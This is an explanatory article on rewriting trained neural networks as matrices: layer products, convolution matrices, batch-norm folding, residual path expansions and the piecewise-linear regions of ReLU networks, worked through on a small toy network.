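# Representing trained neural networks as linear maps: layer products, piecewise-linear regions and their limits

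## What it means for a network to be linear

An artificial neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might have. It is made of layers, and nearly every layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. This multiplication is linear, and mathematicians have understood linear functions well since the nineteenth century. Most layers then apply a nonlinear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero or rescaling the whole list to a standard size. Without these steps, a deep network could compute only what a single layer can.

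Researchers have found several ways to rewrite a trained network, or part of one, as multiplication by a single matrix. Each way amounts to a different claim about the network, but researchers tend to describe them all by saying that the network "is linear". Distinguishing these claims requires some linear algebra, a list of the parts of a network and a small worked example. A harder question is whether a matrix that reproduces a network's output also explains how the network computed it.

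### Linear maps, matrices and derivatives

A vector is a list of numbers. A function f from vectors to vectors is a linear map if it preserves sums and scaling: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any number c. Every linear map multiplies x by some matrix M. Each output is the sum of one row's entries multiplied by the matching entries of x. A linear map always sends the zero vector to zero. An affine map, f(x) = Mx + b, also adds a constant vector b, called the bias, so it sends the zero vector to b. Machine-learning papers often call an affine map a "linear layer".

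Applying one linear map after another gives a linear map whose matrix is the product of the two, since B(Ax) = (BA)x. Composing two affine maps also gives an affine map, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Any number of affine layers with no nonlinearity between them is therefore equivalent to a single affine layer.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the output space, and Σ holds a gain, or singular value, for each pair. Applying M measures how much of the input lies along each direction in V, multiplies that amount by the gain, and outputs the result along the paired direction in U. The number of non-zero gains is the rank of M. If a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix has only five sizeable gains, its output depends almost entirely on five directions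 in the input.

A function that is not linear can still be approximated near a point x using its Jacobian, J(x), the matrix of its derivatives at x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The Jacobian gives the best linear estimate of small changes: f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + J(x)h. If f is linear, J equals M at every point. Otherwise J usually varies from point to point, and J(x) times x need not equal f(x), because the Jacobian describes how the output changes rather than the output itself. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x² is 2x, and 2x times x is 2x², twice the value of f(x).

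### Why anyone wants a matrix

Linearity is attractive mainly because the inputs' contributions add up. If y = Mx, then output i is the sum over j of M_ij·x_j. Each input has a definite share of the output, the shares sum to the total, and no share depends on the value of any other input. Nonlinear functions can't be divided this way. If a network multiplies 3 by 4, there is no good answer to how much of the 12 came from the 3. Popular methods for dividing credit among a network's inputs, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give approximate answers. According to Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), a matrix appeals to biologists because it gives exact answers about, for example, how much each gene contributed to where a network placed a cell on a map of cell types.

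A matrix can also be inspected. Each row is a template whose output is large when the input resembles it. The rank is the number of independent input directions that affect the output, and the singular vectors identify them. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gave a language model the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" and translated the largest rows of the resulting matrices back into words, which included "bridge" and "Marin".

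### The parts of a network

| Part | What it computes | Linear in its input? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | Wx + b | Affine; linear if b is zero |
| Convolutional layer | A weighted sum over each small patch of the input, with the same weights at every position | Affine; linear if it has no bias |
| ReLU | max(0, x) for each number | No, though it is linear on either side of zero |
| Smooth activation (Swish, GELU) | For Swish, x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 | No |
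| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | Swish(Wx) times Zx, entry by entry | No |
| Normalisation (LayerNorm, RMSNorm) | The vector divided by a measure of its own size or spread | No |
| Softmax attention | A weighted average of vectors from several positions, with weights that depend on the input | No, though it is linear if the weights stay fixed |
| Residual connection | x + g(x), where g is some other part of the network | Only if g is |

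Convolution is also linear, because it is multiplication by a very large matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights across its rows.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Attention is the part that carries information between positions. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) give the standard formula in *Transformers are RNNs*. Three weight matrices turn the sequence x into queries Q, keys K and values V, and the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)·V, where D is the length of a query vector. The product QKᵀ scores every position against every other, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. V is linear in x, but the output is not, because the weights that multiply V also depend on x, through Q and K.

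Each nonlinear part in the table multiplies something linear in the input by a factor that also depends on the input. For ReLU the factor is 1 or 0, for Swish it is the sigmoid, for normalisation it is one over the size of the vector, and for attention it is the set of softmax weights. The ReLU factor can stay constant as the input changes, while the other factors shift with almost any change. This difference determines how far the input can move from its starting point before the matrix is no longer valid.

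### A toy network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's first layer is affine, with weight rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and bias (0, −1). A ReLU and an output layer with the single row (2, 1) follow. At the input (2, 0), the hidden units output 2 and 1, so the network outputs 5. At (0, 2), the first hidden unit has a value of −2 before the ReLU, which sets it to 0. The second hidden unit outputs 1, so the network outputs 1.

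An affine map sends the midpoint of two inputs to the average of their outputs. Here the midpoint is (1, 1) and the average output is 3, but the network returns 1 at the midpoint. So no matrix, with or without a bias, reproduces even this small network on all inputs.

### Five claims in the same words

A network is linear in the literal sense if one matrix gives its output for every input. Anyone with that matrix could predict the output for any new input, and could recover the matrix by feeding the network inputs in which only one coordinate is nonzero. Theorists study such networks, which they make by leaving out the activation functions, but practical networks are not linear in this sense. Even the blog post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* acknowledges in a footnote that a completely linear network would just do linear regression with more computation than necessary.

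A weaker claim is that the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and one affine map holds throughout each. This is true of any network that contains only affine layers and ReLUs. In the toy network, f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 wherever both hidden units are on. A reader can use this formula to predict the output exactly for a new input, after checking that the input turns both units on. At (3, 0), both are on and the output is 8. At (0, 2), the first unit is off, and the formula gives −3 while the network gives 1.

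Networks with smooth activations, normalisation or attention are generally not even piecewise linear. The weaker claim that remains is that each input has its own matrix, which gives the right output at that input. Swish, which multiplies a number x by sigmoid(x), shows the limits of such a matrix. At x = 2 the sigmoid factor is 0.88, so multiplying by 0.88 gives the exact output, 1.76. At x = 3 the same multiplier gives 2.64, but the true value is 2.86. It also gets small changes around x = 2 wrong, because the slope of Swish there is 1.09. A matrix computed for one input therefore can't predict the output for a new input, which needs its own matrix.

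Golden builds matrices of this sort for whole language models by treating the input-dependent factors as constants, and states clearly that each matrix holds only for the text it came from. The phrase "locally linear" in the title is unfortunate, since most readers will take it to mean that the matrix also holds for nearby inputs. The later Arcadia Science article, which Golden co-wrote, uses the better term "pointwise linear". It also acknowledges that the analyst now has a large collection of linear models to interpret instead of one nonlinear network.

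Another option is to find the single matrix that best fits the network over a dataset, without requiring an exact match. Suppose the toy network's dataset is the four corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 1. The best affine fit is 0.25 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which misses every corner by exactly 0.25. Errors on new inputs from the same source should be about as large as those on the dataset, but errors on other inputs may be much larger. The fit is off by 0.75 in the middle of the square, and at (3, 0) it gives 4.75 where the network gives 8.

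One commenter on the blog post proposes testing approximate linearity directly by drawing samples x and y from a standard dataset, measuring how far f(x + y) is from f(x) + f(y) and how far f(kx) is from k·f(x), and comparing the gaps with the typical distance between two outputs. The test would take little compute, but it seems too strict. A perfectly affine network with a large bias would fail it. The sum of two photographs is also, as another commenter points out, something like one semi-transparent picture laid over another, which is unlike the images the network was trained on. Fitting a matrix and measuring its error on fresh examples avoids both problems.

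The last of the five claims is that the network becomes linear after a change of coordinates. An encoder turns the input into a vector z, a matrix acts on z, and a decoder may then turn the result into the output. Beren's blog post describes a picture of this kind, as a deliberate oversimplification, with a nonlinear encoder and decoder on either side of a space in which adding and scaling vectors has sensible effects. Given the encoder and decoder, a reader could predict the output for every new input, but the encoder and decoder may contain all of the network's complexity. In the toy network, let z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Then f = 2z₁ + z₂ for every input, but we learn nothing new from this. The claim is informative only if there is a limit on how complicated the encoder and decoder can be.

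### Namesakes

Theorists also call a network linear when it is linear in its weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that as a network's layers grow wider, it trains more like a model that is linear in the changes to its weights, though "not usually" in its inputs. The literature discusses this result in terms of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. *Fit without fear* (2021) also notes that the model is not a linear predictor in the input. In the toy network, doubling the two output weights while x is fixed doubles the output, but f still bends as x changes. Networks without activation functions are linear in the input but not in the weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another.

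Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal activation vectors, so adding a certain vector might turn "king" into "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025. They separate a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, although results depend on which concept is tested. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that read the internal vectors were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% at telling "mine" from "yours".

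A model can store a concept as a direction and still compute that direction from its input through a highly nonlinear function, so linear features do not make the network itself a linear map. The two ideas are easy to confuse. In the comments under Beren's post, one reader asked what was supposed to be linear in what, and Beren replied that the claim was about the internal space of features and that the mapping from input to output is clearly nonlinear.

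Finally, the "linear" in "linear attention" refers to cost. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a product φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ is a simple fixed function. This let them regroup the multiplication from (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V to φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV), which avoids comparing tokens in pairs, so the cost grows in proportion to length. Variants of the idea are now widely used. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, MiniMax-01 and Nemotron-H among the recent models that have some form of it. However, linear attention is not a linear function of its input. In the simplest version given in *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026), the output is a sum of products of a value, a key and a query, each computed from the input, so without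 φ, doubling the input multiplies the output by eight.

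## Multiplying the layers into one matrix

The most direct way to turn a network into a matrix is to leave out its activation functions and multiply its weight matrices. If the weight matrices are W₁ to W_L, the layer product is W = W_L…W₂W₁, with the first layer on the right because it acts on the input first. A network without activation functions applies exactly this matrix to its input, plus a bias if its layers have biases. For any other network, the product is the matrix it would apply if its activation functions returned their inputs unchanged.

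Without its ReLUs and biases, the toy network's layers multiply to 2·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, −1). These are the coefficients in 3x₁ − x₂ − 1, the network's output wherever both hidden units are on. Where a unit is off, the product can be badly wrong. Near (0, 2), for example, the first unit is off and the network's output rises with x₂, but the product's coefficient for x₂ is −1.

The narrowest layer limits the rank of the product. Suppose a network takes 1,000 numbers, passes them through a hidden layer of 10 units and returns 1,000 numbers. The hidden layer reduces every input to 10 numbers, so every output is a weighted sum of the same 10 vectors. In general, the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any of its factors, and the rank of a factor can't exceed its number of rows or columns. Here W has a million entries but a rank of at most 10, and the two factors have only 20,000 entries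 in total.

Multiplying the layers also discards information. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ changes the values of the hidden units but leaves W₂W₁ unchanged. So the product does not determine what the hidden units compute, even in a network with no activation functions, where it gives the correct output for every input.

### Convolutions as matrices

A convolutional layer applies the same weights, called the kernel, at each position in its input. If the kernel is (a, b, c) and the input is a signal of five numbers, the layer produces three outputs by multiplying the signal by a matrix with the rows (a, b, c, 0, 0), (0, a, b, c, 0) and (0, 0, a, b, c). This is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that the values along each diagonal are equal. If the kernel wraps around from the end of the signal to the start, each row is the row above it shifted one place, with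 the last entry moved to the front, and the matrix is circulant. For an image, the matrix is made of Toeplitz or circulant blocks, which are themselves arranged in the same pattern. A layer with several channels, which are parallel grids of values such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph, has one such block matrix for every pair of input and output channels.

Two convolutions in a row make one convolution with a larger kernel. Suppose the first layer computes yᵢ = xᵢ + 2xᵢ₊₁ and the second computes zᵢ = yᵢ + 3yᵢ₊₁. Substituting gives zᵢ = xᵢ + 5xᵢ₊₁ + 6xᵢ₊₂, a single convolution with the kernel (1, 5, 6). The arithmetic is the same as multiplying the polynomials 1 + 2t and 1 + 3t. Kernels of widths j and k combine into one of width j + k − 1, so two 3×3 kernels make a 5×5 kernel. With one channel, most 5×5 kernels can't be split into two 3×3 kernels, because a 5×5 kernel has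 25 weights and two 3×3 kernels have only 18 between them. If the layers pad the image with zeros, the combined kernel also gives different results near the border, because the second layer uses zeros where the combined kernel would use values computed by the first layer.

The SVD of a convolution's matrix gives the layer's gain in every direction, but for a 64×64 grid with 64 channels, that matrix has 262,144 rows and nearly 69 billion entries. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to compute all the singular values without building the matrix, if the kernel wraps around at the edges.

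Their method depends on how circulant matrices change waves. For four numbers in a circle, the kernel (1, −1) subtracts from each number its right-hand neighbour. A constant signal becomes zero, and the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) doubles to (2, −2, 2, −2). A wave that completes one cycle in four steps is shifted and grows by a factor of √2, and there are two independent waves of this kind. The singular values are therefore 0, √2, √2 and 2. We can get all four at once by taking the magnitudes of the kernel's discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each wave the kernel contains.

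With m channels on an n×n grid, the layer mixes channels but still keeps different frequencies separate. Sedghi and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the kernel for each pair of channels and collect the results for each frequency into an m×m matrix. The singular values of all these matrices together are the singular values of the whole layer. For the layer above, this means decomposing 4,096 matrices of size 64×64. The method takes two lines of code, and its running time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix.

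Sedghi and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained ResNet-v2 image classifier. The first layer had the largest singular values, but most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. They also trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and capped the singular values of each convolution every 100 steps. The capped matrix is still a convolution, but its kernel may cover the whole image, so they then set the kernel's entries outside the original window, such as 3×3, to zero. This makes the cap approximate. The test error was 6.2% without a cap and 5.3% with a cap of 0.5. To their surprise, it rose only to 6.7% with a cap of 0.1, even though the largest singular values without a cap were between 2.5 and 2.8.

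An older shortcut reshapes the kernel into a much smaller matrix and uses that matrix's singular values instead. The largest is often quite different from the layer's true maximum gain, but capping it worked as well on CIFAR-10 as capping the exact value. The exact values therefore matter more for understanding a layer than for training it this way.

Most practical layers don't wrap around, so *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) computes the singular values for the wrap-around case and then adjusts them. For layers with a stride above 1, whose kernel skips positions as it moves, there was no known practical algorithm for computing all the singular values, according to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), though repeated multiplication can find the largest and smallest.

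### Folding in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a trained scale γ and shift β. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so the output for one example depends on which others are in the batch. After training, fixed averages usually replace these batch values. The operation is then an affine map and can be merged into the preceding layer.

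If that layer computes z = Wx + b, batch normalisation returns γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With s = γ/√(σ² + ε), the output is (sW)x + s(b − μ) + β. This is a single affine layer with new weights and a new bias, and it matches the original pair of layers on every input, apart from rounding. Each output channel has its own s, which multiplies that channel's row of W or, in a convolution, its kernel. For example, if the mean is 3, the square root is 2, γ is 4 and β is 1, then s is 2 and batch normalisation returns 2z − 5.

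Anyone who reads a network's weights should do this first, because a row of tiny weights may have a large s. Batch normalisation probably also explains why the CIFAR-10 network coped with such a low cap. During training it divides the layer's output by the spread of that output, so shrinking all the layer's weights together has almost no effect on the normalised result.

Folding needs a linear layer immediately before the normalisation. In some residual networks, the first batch normalisation in a block acts on a sum that also continues along the skip connection, so no single layer can absorb it, although it is still affine. Instance normalisation is not affine, because even after training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the image being processed. In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) make it linear by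 freezing both statistics at their values for one image, which gives a matrix for that image only. The normalisation in transformers has the same problem.

### Residual connections and paths

With a residual connection, a linear layer with weights W becomes I + W, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying two of them gives

(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁.

Each term corresponds to a path through the network. The input can skip both layers, pass through just one, or pass through both. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths, and C(n, k) of them pass through exactly k layers. For linear layers, the terms add up exactly to the layer product.

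*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) applied this picture to real image classifiers, which have ReLUs and batch normalisation in every block. Its CIFAR-10 network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, so more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting a block removes half of the paths, whereas deleting any layer of a plain network removes its only path.

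Veit and colleagues tested this by deleting layers from trained networks. Removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network (of the VGG type) reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one block from the residual network hardly changed its performance, though removing one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. Even with ten blocks missing, its error was only around 20%. They also measured the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, along individual paths. It shrank exponentially with the length of the path, and most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. They conclude that the residual network behaves like a collection of shallower networks that don't depend strongly on one another.

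When the blocks contain ReLUs, the network's output is not a sum with one term for each of the 2ⁿ paths in its diagram, because a block's response to a sum is no longer the sum of its responses. For example, ReLU(1 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−3) is 1. There is also a simpler explanation for the deletion results. If each block changes its input only slightly, losing one block shouldn't matter much.

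Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what replaces the path sum when the blocks are nonlinear. They multiply each block F_i by a small number λ and expand in powers of λ. The first-order terms are the blocks' outputs F_i(z) at the original input z. The second-order terms are F′_j(z)F_i(z), where F′_j(z) is the Jacobian of a later block at z. If the blocks are linear, these are the W_jW_i terms of the path expansion. Otherwise the Jacobian changes with the input, and the terms beyond second order involve higher derivatives, which Dherin and Munn describe as much harder to interpret.

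The expansion also helps explain why deep residual networks need normalisation or a substitute for it. Suppose each of 100 linear layers returns its input, so that W is I. With the residual connections, every layer doubles the vector, and the network multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰. If each layer's output is scaled by λ = 1/100 before it is added to the input, the network multiplies the vector by only 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Dherin and Munn could train networks thousands of layers deep without normalisation by setting λ to 1/n, although 1/√n gave better test accuracy.

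A related method, Jet Expansions, interprets a trained network by splitting its computation into paths. It uses a generalisation of Taylor series instead of plain weight products and needs no input data. Its uses include extracting statistics about which short word sequences a language model favours and scoring the model's toxicity.

### Multiplying across an activation

The weights of a layer deep inside a network are hard to interpret because they connect units whose meaning is unclear. One remedy is to multiply back through earlier layers until the inputs are familiar, ignoring the activation functions in between. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the results expanded weights. They compute them by replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and taking the gradient, which for a linear function is its matrix.

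Voss and colleagues take their examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Unit 208 in layer mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from several units that distinguish black-and-white patches from coloured ones. These connections reveal little individually, but expanding them one layer further back shows that the unit responds to the absence of colour in the centre of its field of view. Voss and colleagues also use expanded weights to skip bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few to save computation. Units in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, and the wider layer before them is easier to interpret.

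Multiplying the layers can also give a strong connection a weight of zero. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so the output depends only on x, but the expanded weight from x to the output is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1. Unit 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries between fine texture and smooth areas, whichever side the texture is on. It combines units that detect texture on one side with units that detect it on the other. A texture unit two layers back can strongly excite or inhibit these intermediate units, but the two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the boundary detector appears not to depend on texture.

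Two suggested alternatives are the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units and the gradient for particular examples. The second accounts for which ReLUs are on for each example, and for a ReLU network it gives exact matrices.

Expanding through several layers produces smooth shapes that Voss and colleagues compare to electron orbitals. They aren't sure how to interpret these shapes, and some caution seems wise because repeated convolution smooths things by itself. For example, applying the kernel (1, 1) four times gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), which already looks like a bell curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021) gives stronger evidence that weights are readable. It explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, based on the network's weights, and describes a small network built by hand on the same principles. The hand-built units responded to curves of various radii and orientations much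 as the originals did.

In one theoretical setting, replacing activations with something linear does no harm. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, study a network that learns from data generated by another network with the same architecture and random weights. They assume random inputs, a smooth activation that is symmetric about zero (which excludes ReLU), and a number of training examples that grows in proportion to the width of the layers. They prove that each hidden layer can then be replaced by a rescaling plus random noise without changing the lowest error that any learner could achieve. This does not justify multiplying the layers of a trained network, because the equivalent model has new random weights instead of the product of the old ones, and it learns from its own dataset. According to the paper,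 a network needs much more data to escape this reduction to a linear model.

### Training a network that is linear

Depth adds nothing to what a network without activations can compute, but it changes how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error. It assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and takes the SVD of the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. Each singular value s is the strength of one mode, an association between an input direction and an output direction.

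If the weights start out small and suitably aligned, the modes don't interfere with one another. Let u be the gain that the layer product has learned so far for one mode. Then

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is lower. A single-layer network follows τ·du/dt = s − u instead. The extra factor of u appears because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the other layer's weights, so when both are small, neither can grow quickly. The result is a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off, and strong modes rise first. From a starting gain of 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 after 3.45τ. A single layer starting from zero would half learn both after 0.69τ.

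If the hidden layer has only N units, training ends with the N strongest modes, which together form the best approximation of rank N or lower. Simulations that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with tanh activations (smooth S-shaped functions) did too on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the problem.

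They also examined the layer product before training. If each layer is a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, the product is also orthogonal and all its singular values are 1. If the layers instead have independent random entries, scaled to preserve length on average, the product's singular values become very uneven. In one deep product of 1,000×1,000 matrices, 94% of the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it preserves) fell in the part of the histogram around zero. A product of full-rank layers can therefore come close to losing most of its rank. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, learning took longer with each added layer when the layers started with independent random entries, but not when they started orthogonal.

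### Linear only on paper

Multiplying the layers into one matrix assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The common 32-bit number format can't represent arbitrarily small values at full precision, and some software rounds anything below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude to zero, which makes even addition and multiplication nonlinear near zero. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an example. If min is the smallest normal number in the format, adding 0.4·min to 0.5·min and then multiplying by 1/min gives 0, because the sum rounds to zero. Multiplying each term by 1/min before adding gives 0.9.

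OpenAI used this rounding as an activation function. The network had three affine layers separated only by a division by 2¹²⁵, which pushed the hidden values into the range where rounding matters. When trained with backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, which ignores the rounding, the network reached 94% accuracy on the MNIST training images and 92% on the test images. OpenAI then trained the network with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and measure the effect on the actual output. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images.

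The two runs used different training methods, so backpropagation might have found poor weights. This seems unlikely, since the squared error of a linear network has no local minima other than the best one, though other measures of error can behave differently. The effect is negligible in ordinary networks, which work with much larger numbers. But in OpenAI's network, the exact product of the three weight matrices would not reproduce the outputs, even though the code contains no activation function.

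## How a ReLU network becomes one affine map per region

Multiplying a network's weight matrices together leaves out its ReLUs, but for any single input, each ReLU layer can also be written as a matrix. ReLU multiplies each positive number by 1 and each negative number by 0, so this matrix, called a mask, has those factors on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With each ReLU layer replaced by its mask, the whole network reduces to one affine map, which also holds for any other input that turns the same units on.

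### The local matrix and its bias

Let h₀ be the input x. Each layer l computes z_l = W_l h_{l−1} + b_l, and every layer except the last then computes h_l = ReLU(z_l). A unit is on if its entry in z_l is positive. The mask D_l(x) has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, so h_l = D_l(x)z_l. A network with two layers therefore computes

f(x) = W₂D₁(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = [W₂D₁(x)W₁]x + [W₂D₁(x)b₁ + b₂].

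With L layers, the same substitution gives the local matrix

W(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} … D₁(x) W₁

and the bias

b(x) = b_L + Σ_{i=1}^{L−1} W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} … W_{i+1} D_i(x) b_i.

Each layer's bias passes through all the later masks and weights, just as the input does. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula by induction. If a layer's values before its ReLUs are Ax + c, the next layer's values before its ReLUs are (WDA)x + (WDc + b), where D is the earlier layer's mask and W and b are the next layer's weights and bias.

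Applying a mask has the same effect as deleting every inactive unit and its connections. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, build the local matrix this way, setting the rows and columns of inactive units to zero before multiplying the weights. Building the masks is unnecessary in practice. They stay constant under small changes to the input, so W(x) is also the Jacobian, which standard software computes automatically. The bias is then f(x) − W(x)x.

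In the toy network, W₁ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), b₁ is (0, −1), W₂ is (2, 1) and b₂ is zero. At the input (0, 2), the hidden units are −2 and 1 before the ReLUs, so the mask D₁ has diagonal (0, 1). Then W₂D₁ is (0, 1), the local matrix is (0, 1)W₁ = (1, 1), and the local bias is (0, 1)·(0, −1) = −1. The output is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The same calculation gives the affine maps for the other three masks.

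| Units on | Region | Local matrix | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (3, −1) | −1 | f(2, 1) = 4 |
| Second only | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | f(0, 2) = 1 |
| First only | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | (2, −2) | 0 | f(2, −2) = 8 |
| Neither | x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | f(0, 0.5) = 0 |

These four rows describe the network completely. The layer product, (3, −1), is the local matrix of the first region only. Some networks have no region in which every unit is on. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, the two units are never on together. The layer product is 0, but the local matrix is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x.

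### Where the map changes

The first-layer units of the toy network switch on or off along two lines, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges. With more inputs, each first-layer unit switches at a flat boundary called a hyperplane.

Once we fix which first-layer units are on, the input to each second-layer unit is an affine function of x, so requiring that unit to be on or off adds one linear inequality. Fixing the second layer does the same for the third, and so on through the network. An activation pattern for N ReLU units therefore gives N linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides that may extend forever in some directions.

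A polyhedron of this kind is convex, so if two inputs have the same activation pattern, every input on the line segment between them has it too. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that these regions are convex for any piecewise linear activation. They also point out that researchers often confuse these regions with the largest areas on which the network computes one affine function, which may combine several regions and need not be convex. For example, a network that computes ReLU(min(x₁, x₂)) returns zero on the L-shaped area where either input is negative.

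The output is continuous across the wall between two regions. A unit's value is zero where it switches, so it contributes nothing there whether we count it as on or off. For example, at (1.5, 1.5), on the wall between the first two regions in the table, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 both equal 2.

The local matrix does jump, from (3, −1) to (1, 1). The difference, (2, −2), is the switching unit's outgoing weight, 2, multiplied by its incoming weights, (1, −1). In general, switching one unit changes the local matrix by a column times a row. The row contains the slopes of that unit's value with respect to the input, and the column contains the unit's effects on the outputs. This change has rank at most one and does not affect how the outputs respond to movement along the wall. Gaines and Bi note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) that two regions on either side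 of a wall differ in exactly one unit, except for special choices of weights.

### Why deeper boundaries bend

Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the toy network, with a single unit that computes ReLU(f(x) − 2). This unit switches along the boundary f(x) = 2, which consists of a different line segment or ray in each region it crosses because f has a different formula there. The boundary follows x₁ + x₂ = 3 where only the second of the original units is on, 3x₁ − x₂ = 3 where both are on, and x₁ − x₂ = 1 where only the first is on. These pieces join at (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 0), where the boundary crosses the switching lines of the original units. The boundary does not enter the region where neither original unit is on, because f is zero there. The new unit therefore splits three of the four regions, for a total of seven.

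Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, a unit's boundary lies on a single hyperplane inside each region formed by the earlier layers and can bend only where an earlier unit switches. These bends can make the whole boundary look quite unlike a hyperplane. In an example from Gaines and Bi, three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions, and the boundary of one second-layer unit passes through six of them to form a closed ring. A boundary can also consist of several disconnected pieces.

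*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) covers an exception in which a boundary has an area. If our extra unit computed ReLU(f(x)) instead, its value before the ReLU would be zero throughout the wedge where both original units are off, so the whole wedge would count as boundary. The network's output is still well defined there, since the extra unit outputs zero whether the ReLU multiplies that value by 1 or by 0.

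### How far one map reaches

Because a region's walls are flat, we can calculate how far an input can move in any direction before the map changes. For each unit, we take the value before the ReLU and divide its absolute value by the length of its gradient with respect to the input. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest wall. At (2, 1) in the original toy network, the two units have the values 1 and 2, and both gradients have length √2. The distances are about 0.71 and 1.41, so the map (3, −1) with bias −1 is exact for every input within about 0.71 of (2, 1).

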